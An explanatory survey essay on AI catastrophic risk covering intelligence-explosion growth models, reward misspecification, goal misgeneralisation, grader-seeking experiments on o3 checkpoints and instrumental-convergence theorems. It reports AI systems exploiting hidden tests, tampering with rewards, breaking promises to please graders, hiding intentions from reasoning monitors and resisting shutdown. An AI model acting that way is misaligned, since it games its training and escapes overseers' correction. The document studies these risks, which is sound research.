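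These numbers are shaky. A λ of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles their output, which is the opposite of what economists usually assume. MacAskill and Moorhouse use 0.75 for the economy as a whole. Data on past growth mostly pin down the ratio of λ to β. Keeping that ratio while lowering λ to 0.75 would make *r* about 1.2, and the tenfold speed-up would then take about two and a half years. The ratio is also uncertain, and it has to be above 1 for progress to accelerate. In two of the three areas, the 90% interval includes values below 1. The estimates also come from years when computing power was growing fast, so some of the gains attributed to software may have come from chips.

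### Do ideas get harder to find too quickly?

Thorstad thinks that advocates of an intelligence explosion have not justified such strong assumptions about growth. He compares research to fishing in a pond where the easiest fish are caught first. After adjusting for inflation, American regulators approved more than forty new drugs per billion dollars of research in the 1950s, but fewer than one in the 2000s. AI systems doing research would face the same problem, because the difficulty lies in the subject, regardless of who studies it.

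Thorstad's most relevant example is computer chips. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom considered a model in which *r* is in effect 2, partly because chips had doubled in capacity at regular intervals with what he took to be constant effort. Thorstad replies that the effort needed to sustain this rose eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014. But capacity grew about three-million-fold over the same period, assuming one doubling every two years. Thorstad's correction is fair, but if λ is 1, it lowers *r* only from 2 to about 1.8, so an explosion can still happen even when ideas get much harder to find.

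Other fields look much worse. For the whole economy, MacAskill and Moorhouse use a β of 2.4, which would put *r* well below zero, so their case depends on software being unusual. They cite evidence that doubling research effort has generally more than doubled software performance, and they put the chance of a self-sustaining software loop at roughly even.

### Is intelligence one quantity?

The calculation for chips assumes that AI research ability rises in proportion to capacity, which Thorstad denies. The number of transistors on the best chips grew about 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. In chess and Go, exponential increases in computing power have produced only linear gains in Elo rating, the usual measure of playing strength.

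Ord shows that the result for games depends on the scale. Elo is logarithmic, so a steady gain of 400 points a year multiplies the odds of beating a fixed opponent by ten every year. The same progress is linear in Elo but exponential in odds, and it is unclear which kind of scale is right for intelligence. This weakens Thorstad's evidence, but it is also a problem for anyone who wants to measure *r*, because its value can change with the scale.

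One way around the problem is to let *A* be the number of AI researchers of a given quality that a fixed set of chips can run. This is easy to count, but Ord points out that it describes a "labour explosion", not an intelligence explosion, because a million mediocre researchers may not be able to replace one brilliant one. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) adds that if some research tasks still need people, an explosion can continue only if AI also takes over those tasks quickly enough. Running more copies speeds up only the other tasks, so the human tasks then hold back the rest.

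### Computing power, experiments and time

AI researchers need computing power to test their ideas. If research requires computing power and labour in fixed proportions, millions of AI researchers would spend most of their time waiting for computing power. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, studied four leading AI firms from 2014 to 2024 and got opposite results from two models. Labour could largely replace computing power in the first model, but hardly at all in the second, which allowed for experiments growing along with the largest training runs.

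Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, reply that better algorithms have also reduced the computing power needed for experiments and training runs, so the same chips can run more of them. That helps less if every experiment has to be nearly as large as the newest models, because better algorithms also increase the effective size of those models. The strength of the reply therefore depends largely on whether researchers can use small experiments to predict what will work at full scale. They sometimes can, but Chan and colleagues think there is too little data to settle the question.

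The time needed to train each generation of AI is a separate limit. A large training run can take three months or more, and each generation can speed up the next only once it exists. Ord compares this to a microphone too close to a loudspeaker, where the sound gets louder with each loop but still takes time to travel between them. If each round of AI improvement has a minimum length, the growth in the table for *r* above 1 cannot continue to infinity. Ord thinks progress will likely accelerate as AI replaces slow human work, settle into a much faster exponential, and eventually level off. This would rule out the most extreme curves, but AI could still far exceed human ability.

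### AI's part in AI research in late 2026

AI already does much of the routine work. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the company's merged code as of May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. Chan and colleagues cite a broader figure from Anthropic, that AI completed 26% of research and development work with only high-level human supervision in August 2026, up from 1% in March.

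OpenAI said in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August its research staff were using 3.1 workdays of AI effort for every workday of their own. People still chose the priorities and had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

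The effect on overall progress is smaller than these figures suggest. By the second quarter of 2026, the average contributor at Anthropic was adding eight times as much code a day as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, calculated that this would multiply a researcher's output by about 2.8, the square root of eight, if coding takes half of the researcher's time and AI speeds up nothing else. Kwa's best guess was 2.5, because AI probably helps most with the least important code. Research also depends on computing power, and on one estimate that Kwa cites, a 2.8-fold gain for researchers would speed up overall progress only about 1.8 times. Anthropic had said in April that the effect was "well short of" a doubling.

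None of this measures *r*, which describes how much each further improvement would add once people no longer did essential parts of the work. A speed-up of 1.8 reflects what AI adds while people still do those parts. A company could automate all of its research and then find that *r* was 0.5.

The best public evidence on software progress weighs against an imminent intelligence explosion. METR's *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) compares rates of discovery before and after January 2026. Reports of security flaws rose sharply, but seven measures of progress in algorithms showed no clear acceleration. For example, the chess program Stockfish has gained about 50 Elo points a year from better software since 2013, with no sign of a change. But AI companies may be keeping their best improvements secret, since they have strong commercial reasons to do so.

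Progress in mathematics has sped up somewhat. By August, AI had helped to solve three problems from well-known lists that METR tracks. One of the solutions was a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which concerns when certain systems of equations can be reversed. These results are evidence that AI need not stop at the human level, at least where proofs can be checked. They are only weak evidence about *r*, because a counterexample in algebra does not make the next AI system better at research.

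## Why its goals could differ from what its makers intended

An AI system far more capable than people would be dangerous only if it pursued some goals that people did not want it to pursue. Much of the older evidence about how AI systems acquire such goals comes from small game-playing programs, but researchers can now run similar experiments on large language models.

### Whether AI systems would have goals

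Companies have a commercial reason to build agents. Grace compares two systems that can do the same intellectual work. The first needs a person to decide what the objective requires and ask for each part. The second can work from the objective alone. This saves more human labour, so businesses will often prefer the second system.

A common objection is that language models don't want anything. Gowers raised this with Yudkowsky in January 2025, in an unpublished three-hour recorded conversation, arguing that AI would need to have wants before it could want to kill everyone. Gowers now considers the arguments he made then to be among the first that occur to people, and says they already have well-known replies.

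Proponents usually reply that the argument requires only goal-directed behaviour. People can predict what a chess program will do by treating checkmate as its goal, whether or not it feels anything, and the same would hold for a more capable system.

This leaves open how consistently a system pursues its goal, and Grace thinks a lot depends on that. At one end of Grace's scale is a thermostat, and a little further along is a thermostat that also controls the windows. Much further along is a system that keeps a room at 68 degrees by upgrading the house, buying research and building a mining empire. The extreme case is a *utility maximiser*, which gives every possible outcome *o* a value U(*o*) and always chooses the action *a* with the highest expected value:

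EU(*a*) = Σ P(*o* | *a*) × U(*o*)

P(*o* | *a*) is the probability that the action leads to that outcome, and the sum runs over all outcomes. For many choices of U, such a system would have a use for almost anything it could control. But exact maximisation would take an impossible amount of computation, and useful systems might fall well short of it. Grace imagines an AI that tries to make Walmart profitable. It plans and forecasts like a good manager, but never considers manipulating everybody's brains with nanotechnology, because that isn't part of the pattern of behaviour it follows. Customers might prefer such an AI, just as employers often prefer staff who follow the rules to staff who help the company in unexpected ways.

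Grace wrote this in 2022, when most AI products turned an input into an output and stopped. Companies now train models on long tasks, which can reinforce methods that nobody foresaw. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites METR's evaluations of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, in which the model put exploits into its intermediate submissions to learn about a task's hidden tests. Grace's Walmart manager would not look for this sort of inventive shortcut, though it is far from a drive to control everything.

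### The orthogonality thesis

The orthogonality thesis is that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. If so, a strongly goal-directed system would not necessarily have the good goals that would make it safe, however intelligent it was. The word "almost" is needed because there are exceptions. A very simple program can't aim to lower unemployment, because it has no way to represent unemployment, and a system whose final goal was to be stupid would not stay intelligent for long.

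Chess programs give a simple reason to believe the thesis, because their goal can be changed without changing their skill at pursuing it. A chess program scores positions and searches for moves that lead to high scores. If a programmer reverses the sign of every score, the program will search just as deeply for ways to lose.

The orthogonality thesis is about which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible. It does not claim that all goals are equally likely, or that an AI system will probably have bad ones. Developers train language models on human writing and then reward them for being helpful, so humanlike goals could be rare among all possible goals and still be common in the systems companies build. Anyone who argues that most possible goals would be disastrous for people still has to show that training is likely to produce a disastrous one.

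Greater intelligence might not make an AI more moral. Some people argue that it would, because if there are moral truths, a superintelligence should be able to discover them and would then act on them. But philosophers disagree about whether there are any moral truths to discover. Even if there are, a superintelligence might not act on them. The eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume argued that beliefs do not move anyone to act without some desire. On this view, a machine could know that cruelty is wrong and have no reason to avoid it.

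A defender of the objection can answer that anyone unmoved by a moral truth has not really understood it. But a superintelligence without that understanding might still predict accurately what people would call wrong, which is all it would need to plan around them. People are poor evidence for or against the objection. Some very clever people have been very cruel, and if intelligence does make people kinder, it may do so only because they already have human emotions.

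A more modest version of the objection is harder to dismiss. Perhaps the way people now build AI gives it good values, since the systems learn from an enormous amount of human writing, even if intelligence alone would not. The orthogonality thesis does not address this possibility, which depends on what training does.

### When the score rewards the wrong thing

*Reward misspecification* means that the score used in training differs from what the designers want. It usually happens because they can't measure what they want, so they score something measurable that normally goes with it. Training then strengthens whatever behavior raises the score, and the system may eventually find a way to raise it without doing what the designers want.

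Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, describes an agent whose job was to water tomatoes. Its designers rewarded it for keeping down the number of unwatered tomatoes it could see, so it learned to put a bucket over its head and stop watering. The training algorithm had done its job, since the agent could no longer see any dry tomatoes, but the designers had rewarded the wrong thing.

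The same problem arises in training language models. RLHF rewards answers that people rate highly, and people sometimes prefer a confident wrong answer to a hesitant right one. An automatic check may reward a model for writing a program that passes the tests but does not work. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* describes experiments in which researchers trained language models on four games, each with a loophole. In one game the models could tamper with their own reward, and in another they graded themselves. The models often learned to exploit the loopholes without being told to.

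### When a good score teaches the wrong goal

*Goal misgeneralisation* can happen even when the score rewards what the makers want. The system learns a different goal that happened to earn the same score in training but leads to different behaviour in new situations. In the standard example, researchers rewarded a program for collecting a coin in a video game. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the program learned to run to the right. When the researchers moved the coin, the program still avoided the obstacles skilfully but often ran past the coin.

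More training of the same kind would not have fixed this. If two goals lead to the same actions in every training situation, they earn the same score, so training on that score does not favour either one. The system will probably acquire whichever goal is easier to learn or closer to what it was already doing. Designers can add situations in which the goals conflict, for example by putting the coin in random places, but only if they have thought of the conflict. People who expect the worst often compare this to evolution, which selected humans for leaving descendants but produced people who use contraception.

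Something similar can happen in language models, and ordinary testing may miss it. Zershaaneh Qureshi describes an experiment in which researchers mixed harmful seafood recipes with normal recipes in a model's training data. The model usually behaved normally but became misaligned whenever a prompt mentioned the sea, even when the prompt had nothing to do with food. A tester who didn't know about the recipes would have no reason to ask about the sea.

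None of these examples is close to catastrophic, and Thorstad argues that the difference between minor and catastrophic misalignment matters. An AI system that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would be misaligned. To threaten humanity, a system would have to give far too little weight to people losing control of their future, or value something else so highly that it outweighed that loss.

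### Does it help that models understand morality?

Older warnings about misspecified goals often involve a machine that takes its instructions literally. The computer scientist Stuart Russell imagined asking a superintelligence to cure cancer as quickly as possible. In his example, it gives every living person tumours within weeks, because that is the fastest way to test treatments.

Thorstad thinks language models have made this story much less plausible. He cites the philosophers Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini, who argued in 2023 that such models consistently show a high degree of moral understanding, which makes them much less likely to exploit a badly worded goal. Thorstad tried Russell's example on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that was by then far from the best available. It suggested sensible research strategies, and when he asked whether it would consider infecting everyone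 with tumours, it refused, citing "unnecessary harm". He also expects goals to misgeneralise less as systems learn from a wider range of situations, much as people's goals do.

Grace makes a related point about Yudkowsky's argument that human values are fragile. He argued that if just one were left out, such as our dislike of boredom, the future that best satisfied the rest might be the same perfect moment repeated forever. Grace replies that faces are fragile in the same sense, because a face without a nose looks badly wrong, but image generators that learn from many photographs almost never leave out the nose. A person trying to write down all human values might leave one out, as a child drawing a face from memory might forget the nose, but a system that learned those values from many examples probably would not.

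These are good answers to the fear that an AI would take instructions too literally. People give language models vague instructions every day, and the models usually fill in what was left unsaid. Proponents of the argument reply that knowing what people want is different from being motivated by it. Pretraining rewards a network for predicting text, and a network that predicts moral arguments well has to represent what people consider right and wrong. It would need that knowledge whatever it went on to do, just as a con artist needs to know what the victim values.

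GPT-4o's refusal is therefore good evidence about what the model knows. It is weaker evidence about what a model would do if behaving well lowered its score, because GPT-4o faced no penalty for refusing. The refusal also doesn't show that models are indifferent to morality. Companies also train models to act on what they know, and that training might instil a real concern for people, or it might teach them to produce whatever earns approval. Grace allows for a version of this danger, in which a system understands its situation and only pretends to have the intended values. Its real values could then be almost anything.

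### Learning to please the grader

Højmark and colleagues, at Apollo Research and OpenAI, looked for a way to tell these possibilities apart. They call a model *reward-seeking* to the extent that it bases its behaviour on what it believes its *grader* rewards. The grader is the automatic process that scores the model's outputs. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, a reward-seeking model and a well-meaning one will usually behave alike. The researchers therefore gave models false beliefs that put the grader's rewards in conflict with the developers' wishes.

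Researchers made two copies of a model and trained each on its own set of thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. In one set, the grader preferred one style of code and users preferred another, and in the other set these preferences were reversed. A model that follows users should therefore write in a different style in each case from one that follows the grader. The documents described what each party liked but not how AI models behaved, so the models had no example to copy.

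To check the method, the researchers trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified whom each version had learned to please. The researchers then applied it to checkpoints of OpenAI's o3, copies saved at different points in a training run. Across 14 coding tests, the model increasingly sided with the grader as training went on. Its behaviour changed comparatively little when the choice was between two other parties.

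In another experiment, the model had promised a supervisor to be honest but had to break the promise to complete its task. One copy had learned that the grader rewarded finishing tasks while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty, and the other had learned the reverse. At the early checkpoint, the first copy broke its promise 40% of the time and the second 24%. At the late checkpoint, the figures were 87% and 9%. The difference in belief therefore multiplied the odds of a broken promise by about 2 early in training and by about 68 later on.

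The late checkpoint had broken its promise about as often before it saw any documents, so the striking result is how far the rate fell once the model had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. The model could keep a promise, and often reasoned explicitly about whether to, but its choice depended heavily on what it thought would score well. This is close to a direct example of a system knowing what people want without being motivated by it.

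Training a model to cheat had a similar effect. A version of gpt-oss-120b that had learned to cheat on tests shifted towards the grader's preferences by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the ordinary model.

The o3 checkpoints had received no safety training, so these results do not describe the model that OpenAI released. The researchers also could not rule out that something in the documents favoured one side. The effect may not be general, either. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to repeat the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published checkpoints from before and after its reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, and did not find the effect. Olmo's training differs from o3's in many ways, so this does not refute the original finding, but it is evidence against the idea that any such training will produce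 a reward-seeking model.

### Why varied training may not solve the problem

Thorstad hopes that broader training will narrow the range of errors, which is reasonable for mistakes like running past the coin. But a reward-seeking model can score well in every training situation, so adding more situations will not expose its reward-seeking unless the grader rewards something the developers don't want. In that case, training pushes the model further in the wrong direction.

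A blog post, *Physics of RL*, uses a toy model to ask when reward-seeking should spread. The model resembles the replicator equation that biologists use to describe natural selection. In its simplest form, if *p* is the share of a model's attempts that involve reasoning about the reward, then

d*p*/d*t* = *kp*(1 − *p*)(*R*₁ − *R*₀)

*R*₁ is the average score of those attempts, *R*₀ is the average score of the others, and *k* sets how fast reward-seeking spreads. It spreads when *R*₁ is higher than *R*₀. *R*₁ does not have to be higher, because a model can also learn a separate trick for each task without reasoning about the grader.

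The toy model predicts that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely, because variety leaves less practice for tricks that work in only one task. If an AI makes 1,000 attempts at one game, it can practise a trick that works only in that game up to 1,000 times. If the same 1,000 attempts cover 100 games, it can practise each such trick only about ten times, but the habit of working out what the grader will check can improve in all of them. The prediction assumes that reward-seeking gives an advantage on average and carries over between tasks at least as well as the narrower tricks do. The toy model also treats every attempt as either reward-seeking or not, which its author accepts is unrealistic.

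Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, develops this reasoning into a more general framework. The framework breaks down the pressures that make a trait more or less common during training, and the researchers tested it on several models and training set-ups. It too predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work across many tasks, such as seeking reward. If this is right, broad training could make crude errors rarer but reward-seeking more common. Companies still have strong reasons to train broadly, because they want models that can do many kinds of work.

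### Whether people would notice

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and researchers can read it for signs of reward-seeking, but the reasoning does not always reveal it. Højmark and colleagues report that in tests designed to bring out the behaviour, the two o3 checkpoints wrote about the grader in 30–32% of transcripts but took actions aimed at it in 39–42%. They also cite a monitor that reads the internal activity of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. It detected signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where the prompt did not mention grading and the model wrote nothing about it.

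Researchers at OpenAI tried to stop agents from cheating by penalising them in training when a monitor judged their written reasoning suspicious. A little of this training made the agents more capable and better aligned, but with too much they learned to write reasoning that hid their intentions, and still cheated at a significant rate. This is another case of reward misspecification, because an agent can avoid the penalty by cheating without writing about it. Since it is also hard to tell when written reasoning has stopped being honest, developers may have to avoid training strongly against it, even if that means giving up some of the gains in capability and alignment.

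A reward-seeking model might behave well even where no grader is present, for instance by doing what a good grader would reward. In *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs*, Redwood Research considers reward-seekers more likely, and easier to defend against, than "schemers", which behave well to protect a hidden long-term goal. Copies of a reward-seeking model generally have no common goal, since each pursues only the reward for its own current actions, and many would take little to satisfy. Redwood Research still thinks that reward-seekers far beyond human ability would pose an enormous risk of loss of control. One reason, Højmark and colleagues suggest, is that a sufficiently capable reward-seeker might try to seize the process that determines its reward.

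## Why many different goals would lead an AI to seek power

Reward is only one goal an AI system might pursue, and nobody knows what goals future systems will have. The extinction argument therefore needs a more general claim, called instrumental convergence, which holds that the same means are useful for very different goals. If this is true, people can predict that an AI system would seek power without knowing what it would use the power for.

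### The standard list

The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, described several tendencies he expected in sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design "unless explicitly counteracted". His favourite example is a robot whose goal is to play good chess. It cannot play while it is off, so it has a reason to stop people from turning it off. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, Omohundro (2016) wrote that his nine-year-old nephew had no trouble with this argument, although people at his lectures had objected angrily.

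In 2012 Bostrom gave the definition that most later writers use. As Thorstad quotes it, certain means would make an agent more likely to achieve its goal "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations". Bostrom inferred that many intelligent agents would probably pursue those means. The usual list has four:

- *Survival*: a robot that someone sends to fetch coffee, in an example from Scientific American, cannot fetch it if it is dead, so it has a reason to disable its own off switch.
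- *Unchanged goals*: if somebody reprograms the chess robot to play checkers, it will play less chess, which is a bad result by the standard of its present goal.
- *Resources*: the chess robot could use more computing power, as well as money for chess books and tutors, as *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013) points out.
- *Self-improvement*: better reasoning and better technology would help with almost any goal.

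All four are ways to gain or keep power, which in this debate means the ability to bring about outcomes. An AI could pursue them without an instinct for survival or a love of money.

*AI prediction case study 5* divides Omohundro's thesis into a weaker claim, that an AI could end up with these drives, and a stronger one, that it very likely would. It found that Omohundro's paper gives strong evidence for the weaker claim. Most later debate has been about the stronger one.

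### A small example

Suppose an agent can either shut down or keep running and later choose among three outcomes, A, B and C. Nobody knows what the agent values, so assume that the values of shutdown, A, B and C are drawn independently at random from the same distribution, with no ties. Each of the four outcomes is then equally likely to be the best, so there is a three-in-four chance that the agent does better by avoiding shutdown.

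If *n* outcomes lie behind the second action, the probability that one of them is the best is

*n*/(*n* + 1)

With nine outcomes it is 90%, and with 99 it is 99%.

The agent in this example has no special dislike of shutting down. If it had to choose between shutdown and outcome A alone, it would choose shutdown half the time. Staying on is usually better only because the agent gets to choose again later. The philosopher Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), proves a result that makes this clear. If the second action led to A, B or C by lottery, with no further choice, then random goals would favour each action equally often. (This assumes that values above and below the average are equally likely.)

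The example also assumes that the agent can shut down only by choosing to do so now. An agent that stays on can often shut itself down later, in which case staying on keeps all four outcomes available. Then it is at least as good for any goal whatever. If *S* is a set of outcomes, *T* is a larger set that includes all of *S*, and U(*o*) is the value the agent gives to outcome *o*, then

max U(*o*) over *T* ≥ max U(*o*) over *S*

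because the best outcome in *S* is also in *T*. This does not depend on random goals or on counting outcomes. Even an agent that wanted nothing except to shut down would lose nothing by keeping its options open, as long as doing so was free and it did not mind waiting.

In practice, an AI usually has to give something up to gain more options. Gallow imagines an AI whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible. If it stopped to gather resources or improve its own mind, the milk would arrive later.

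### The power-seeking theorems

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) proved much more general versions of the small example in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They used a model called a Markov decision process, in which an agent moves between a finite number of states and a *reward function* gives each state a number. A *policy* is a rule for choosing actions, and an optimal policy earns the most total reward possible, where later rewards usually count for less.

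Turner and colleagues take any reward function and consider every way of reassigning its numbers to the states, so they do not have to assume that goals are random. In the small example, suppose that the four outcomes are worth 3, 2, 1 and 0. These numbers can be assigned in 24 ways. Shutdown gets the 3 in six of them, and A, B or C gets it in the other 18. This is the sense in which "most" reward functions favour keeping options open.

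The general theorem compares two actions, *a* and *b*. Suppose that the futures the agent can reach through *a* include a copy of the futures it can reach through *b*, with different states in the same arrangement, and that it cannot reach either set in any other way. Then for any reward function, at least as many ways of reassigning its rewards among states favour *a* as favour *b*.

A related theorem covers agents that maximise their average reward over an unlimited time. That average depends on where the agent ends up, and shutdown is a single state it can never leave. Turner and colleagues illustrate this with the video game Pac-Man. If a ghost catches the player, the game stays on the "game over" screen for good, whereas a surviving player can settle into thousands of other patterns. Most reward functions therefore favour staying alive, although hardly any of them resemble the game's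 real scoring.

Turner and colleagues also define power itself, as the average value of the best an agent could do from a given state:

POWER(*s*) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × average of [V\*(*s*) − R(*s*)]

Here V\*(*s*) is the total reward from an optimal policy that starts in state *s*, and R(*s*) is the reward for being in *s*, which the agent can no longer affect. The discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count, and the fraction in front keeps the totals on a common scale. The average is over possible reward functions. If every reward is a random number between 0 and 1, the power of a shutdown state is 1/2, the average of one draw. A state from which the agent can choose either of two places to stay permanently has a power of 2/3, the average of the higher of two draws.

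More power is not always better, even in this model. Turner and colleagues describe an environment in which one move leads to a state with a power of 3/4 and another to a state with a power of 2/3. The move to the state with more power is best for only a third of randomly chosen goals, because it is a detour for the rest.

The theorems assume that the agent can see the whole state of its environment and that it acts optimally. Real AI systems rarely do either. Turner and colleagues expect their main conclusions to hold more widely, but they say they have not proved that a superintelligence would seek power. They only conjecture that agents would also accumulate resources at others' expense. Thorstad points out that an AI that resists being shut down will not necessarily try to disempower humanity.

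### Goals that come from training

The most serious limitation is that nobody chooses an AI system's goals by shuffling the values assigned to outcomes. Thorstad considers a person who can help an old lady across the street or rob her, and who values these outcomes at 1 and −100. Swapping the numbers produces someone who thinks robbery is mildly good and helping is terrible, but this does not show that the person could easily have turned out that way. Adding blackmail and murder as options greatly increases the number of reassignments that favour crime, but does not make the person any more likely to commit a crime.

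The count of outcomes also depends on how they are divided up. Thorstad imagines replacing the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that an agent can move around in but never leave, where it does harmless things like counting sheep. If Dreamland has 97 states and there are three outcomes outside it, 97% of random goals in the small example would favour Dreamland. It is far more plausible that a sophisticated agent would see that the 97 states are much the same and value them similarly than that adding Dreamland would be such an easy way to make AI safe. But then the number of states is a poor guide to what an agent will do, and this applies to the original theorem too. The objection does not affect the simpler point that a free extra option never makes an agent worse off.

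As a rough calculation, suppose that in 95% of cases training gives an AI a goal that favours shutting down when asked, and in the other 5% it gives a completely random goal. In the small example, the AI would avoid shutdown in 3.75% of cases (0.05 × 0.75). If the other action led to 99 possible outcomes, the figure would rise only to 4.95%. The result therefore depends much more on how often training fails than on the number of options. The theorems bear only on the 0.75, and the 5% depends on how hard alignment is, a separate premise in Carlsmith's argument.

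Even failed training would not produce a random goal, so power-seeking could be less or more likely than the theorems suggest. According to *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026), arguments for instrumental convergence tend to assume an agent with one overriding goal, whereas a model trained on human texts would have many values that balance one another.

How reassuring this is depends partly on what people would do with great power. Thorstad thinks most people find the prospect of ruling the world unappealing. In *Misalignment or misuse?*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) think it plausible that many people would take control of humanity if they could do so securely. Both could be right, since "many" need not be a majority, but a developer would not want to deploy a superintelligence that resembled the people who would take control. Training can also directly strengthen habits that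 help an agent complete its tasks. If companies reward agents for finishing long tasks, and having more resources helps, the agents could learn to acquire resources without any general theory of why power is useful.

### When one option gives more power than another

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, examines how much can be said about an agent whose goals are unknown. The paper models the agent as a utility maximiser with random values. No outcome is more likely than another to get a high value, nothing is ruled out, and the agent is not indifferent to everything. Tarsney describes an option by the *lotteries* it makes available, meaning the sets of probabilities over outcomes that the agent could bring about.

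He compares four definitions of "more power":

| Option X gives more power than option Y if the agent can use X to | How likely a random agent is to choose X |
|---|---|
| bring about every lottery that Y allows, and others too | more likely than not |
| improve on everything Y allows, in every direction | certain (probability 1) |
| bring about a copy of every lottery that Y allows, with the outcomes swapped around, and others too | at least as likely as not |
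| improve, in every direction, on such a copy | more likely than not |

These definitions cover several items on the standard list. An agent that survives can usually get the result its death would have produced by doing nothing, so survival gives it more power as defined in the first row. Money, energy and computing power come close to meeting the definition in the second row if they help with any goal at all. Free information never takes options away, because the agent can ignore it. This is closely related to a theorem by I. J. Good, who also predicted the intelligence explosion.

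Gallow warns that such results can be true almost by definition. If "power" means a free ability to get what one wants, then it is useful, but so are free birthday candles. Tarsney replies that his results also have consequences for what an agent would risk. In the second row, any agent that was not indifferent to everything would accept some small chance of a bad outcome to move from Y to X.

But real choices rarely fit these definitions, because gaining one ability usually means giving up another. Tarsney proves that no definition of power can both rank every pair of options and reliably predict which one a random agent will favour. Suppose there are four outcomes and two options. The first option lets the agent rule out any one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. The second lets it raise any one outcome to a probability of 1/2, leaving the others at 1/6 each.

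An agent might be able to either rule out one outcome or make one outcome more likely. If it is happy with everything except one disaster, it should rule out the disaster. If good outcomes are worth 1 and the disaster 0, this has an expected value of 1, compared with 5/6 for making a good outcome more likely. An agent that wants only one particular outcome should make that outcome more likely, which has an expected value of 1/2, compared with 1/3 for ruling out another outcome. Neither option gives more power in general, so predicting the agent's choice requires knowing what kind of goals it has.

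This problem shrinks as an agent gets closer to *absolute power*, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. Absolute power includes every other option, so no agent of this kind could prefer another position. No agent could fully attain it, but Tarsney shows that coming very close would be nearly as attractive. Most such agents would therefore be tempted by near-absolute power, unless seeking it had very serious drawbacks or they already expected to do very well without it.

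The prediction is much weaker for an AI in a world like today's, where even the most powerful people cannot control everything and where seeking power is risky and can mean giving up other good things, such as a quiet private life. So this part of the argument depends on how much AI systems could achieve. A moderately capable AI might have little reason to seek power even if a superintelligence with the same goals had a strong reason to.

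An agent can also gain power without taking it from anyone. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza, all so deferential that they would go along with whatever toppings anyone suggested. Each friend has absolute power over the pizza. Agents compete for power when they want different things and will not defer to one another, so the argument depends on misalignment as well as instrumental convergence.

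### From useful to catastrophic

Thorstad separates three claims that people often conflate. The first is that power would be *useful* for a wide range of goals, the second is that a wide range of agents would *pursue* it, and the third is that they would pursue it *to a catastrophic degree*, far enough to permanently disempower humanity if they succeeded. The extinction argument requires the third claim, but most of the formal results concern usefulness.

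Thorstad gives the example of robbing a bank. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, and he does pursue it, since he hopes to be paid every month. But he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. An AI could likewise find power useful, and even seek some of it, without being willing to sacrifice humanity for more. The power could also serve a harmless goal, such as saving the whales.

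Gallow also argues that an agent may not seek power that would help it, because gaining power has costs. Being a billionaire would help him, but he does not try to become one because he values the time it would take more than the money. A common answer is that a superintelligence could gain power so easily that the costs would be negligible. Gallow replies that a cost is something an agent doesn't want, so anyone who assumes that the costs are low is already assuming something about the agent's goals.

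Gallow investigated which choices random goals would favour and found only three general tendencies. Agents lean towards actions that leave less to chance, towards actions that allow more choices later, and, in many decisions, towards keeping their present goals. The last tendency can follow from the same arithmetic as the small example. Suppose an agent can either keep its goals and then choose between two outcomes, or change its goals in a way that commits it to a third. If the values of all three outcomes are drawn at random in the same way, keeping its goals is better two times in three.

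*A timing problem for instrumental convergence* (2025) disputes even the claim that an AI has instrumental reason to preserve its goals. It argues that an agent that abandons a goal has not thereby failed to take the means to a goal it has. This may show that changing one's goals is not irrational, but it does less to show that an AI would allow the change, since an agent that compares futures by its current goals will still usually prefer those in which it keeps them.

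Gallow finds no general tendency towards survival, resources or self-improvement, and concludes that the instrumental convergence thesis is "mostly false". He argues that having more choices is different from staying alive. In one of his examples, an agent can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of dying. Each time it survives, it faces the same choice again. The safe option leads to no further choices, so most of the agent's possible plans begin with roulette, and an agent with random goals would probably play.

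The example is valid, but it depends on a rule that the safe option ends the game. Outside such games, an agent's choices usually end when it dies. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung also note that most of Gallow's paper is about one-off decisions, whereas an AI that sought power would make a long series of them. His results for series of decisions agree with the small example, but they do not support a jump from "more likely than some alternative" to "likely". Gallow compares this to asking people for a number between one and a billion. They are more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but very unlikely to say either.

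### When taking control would be worth it

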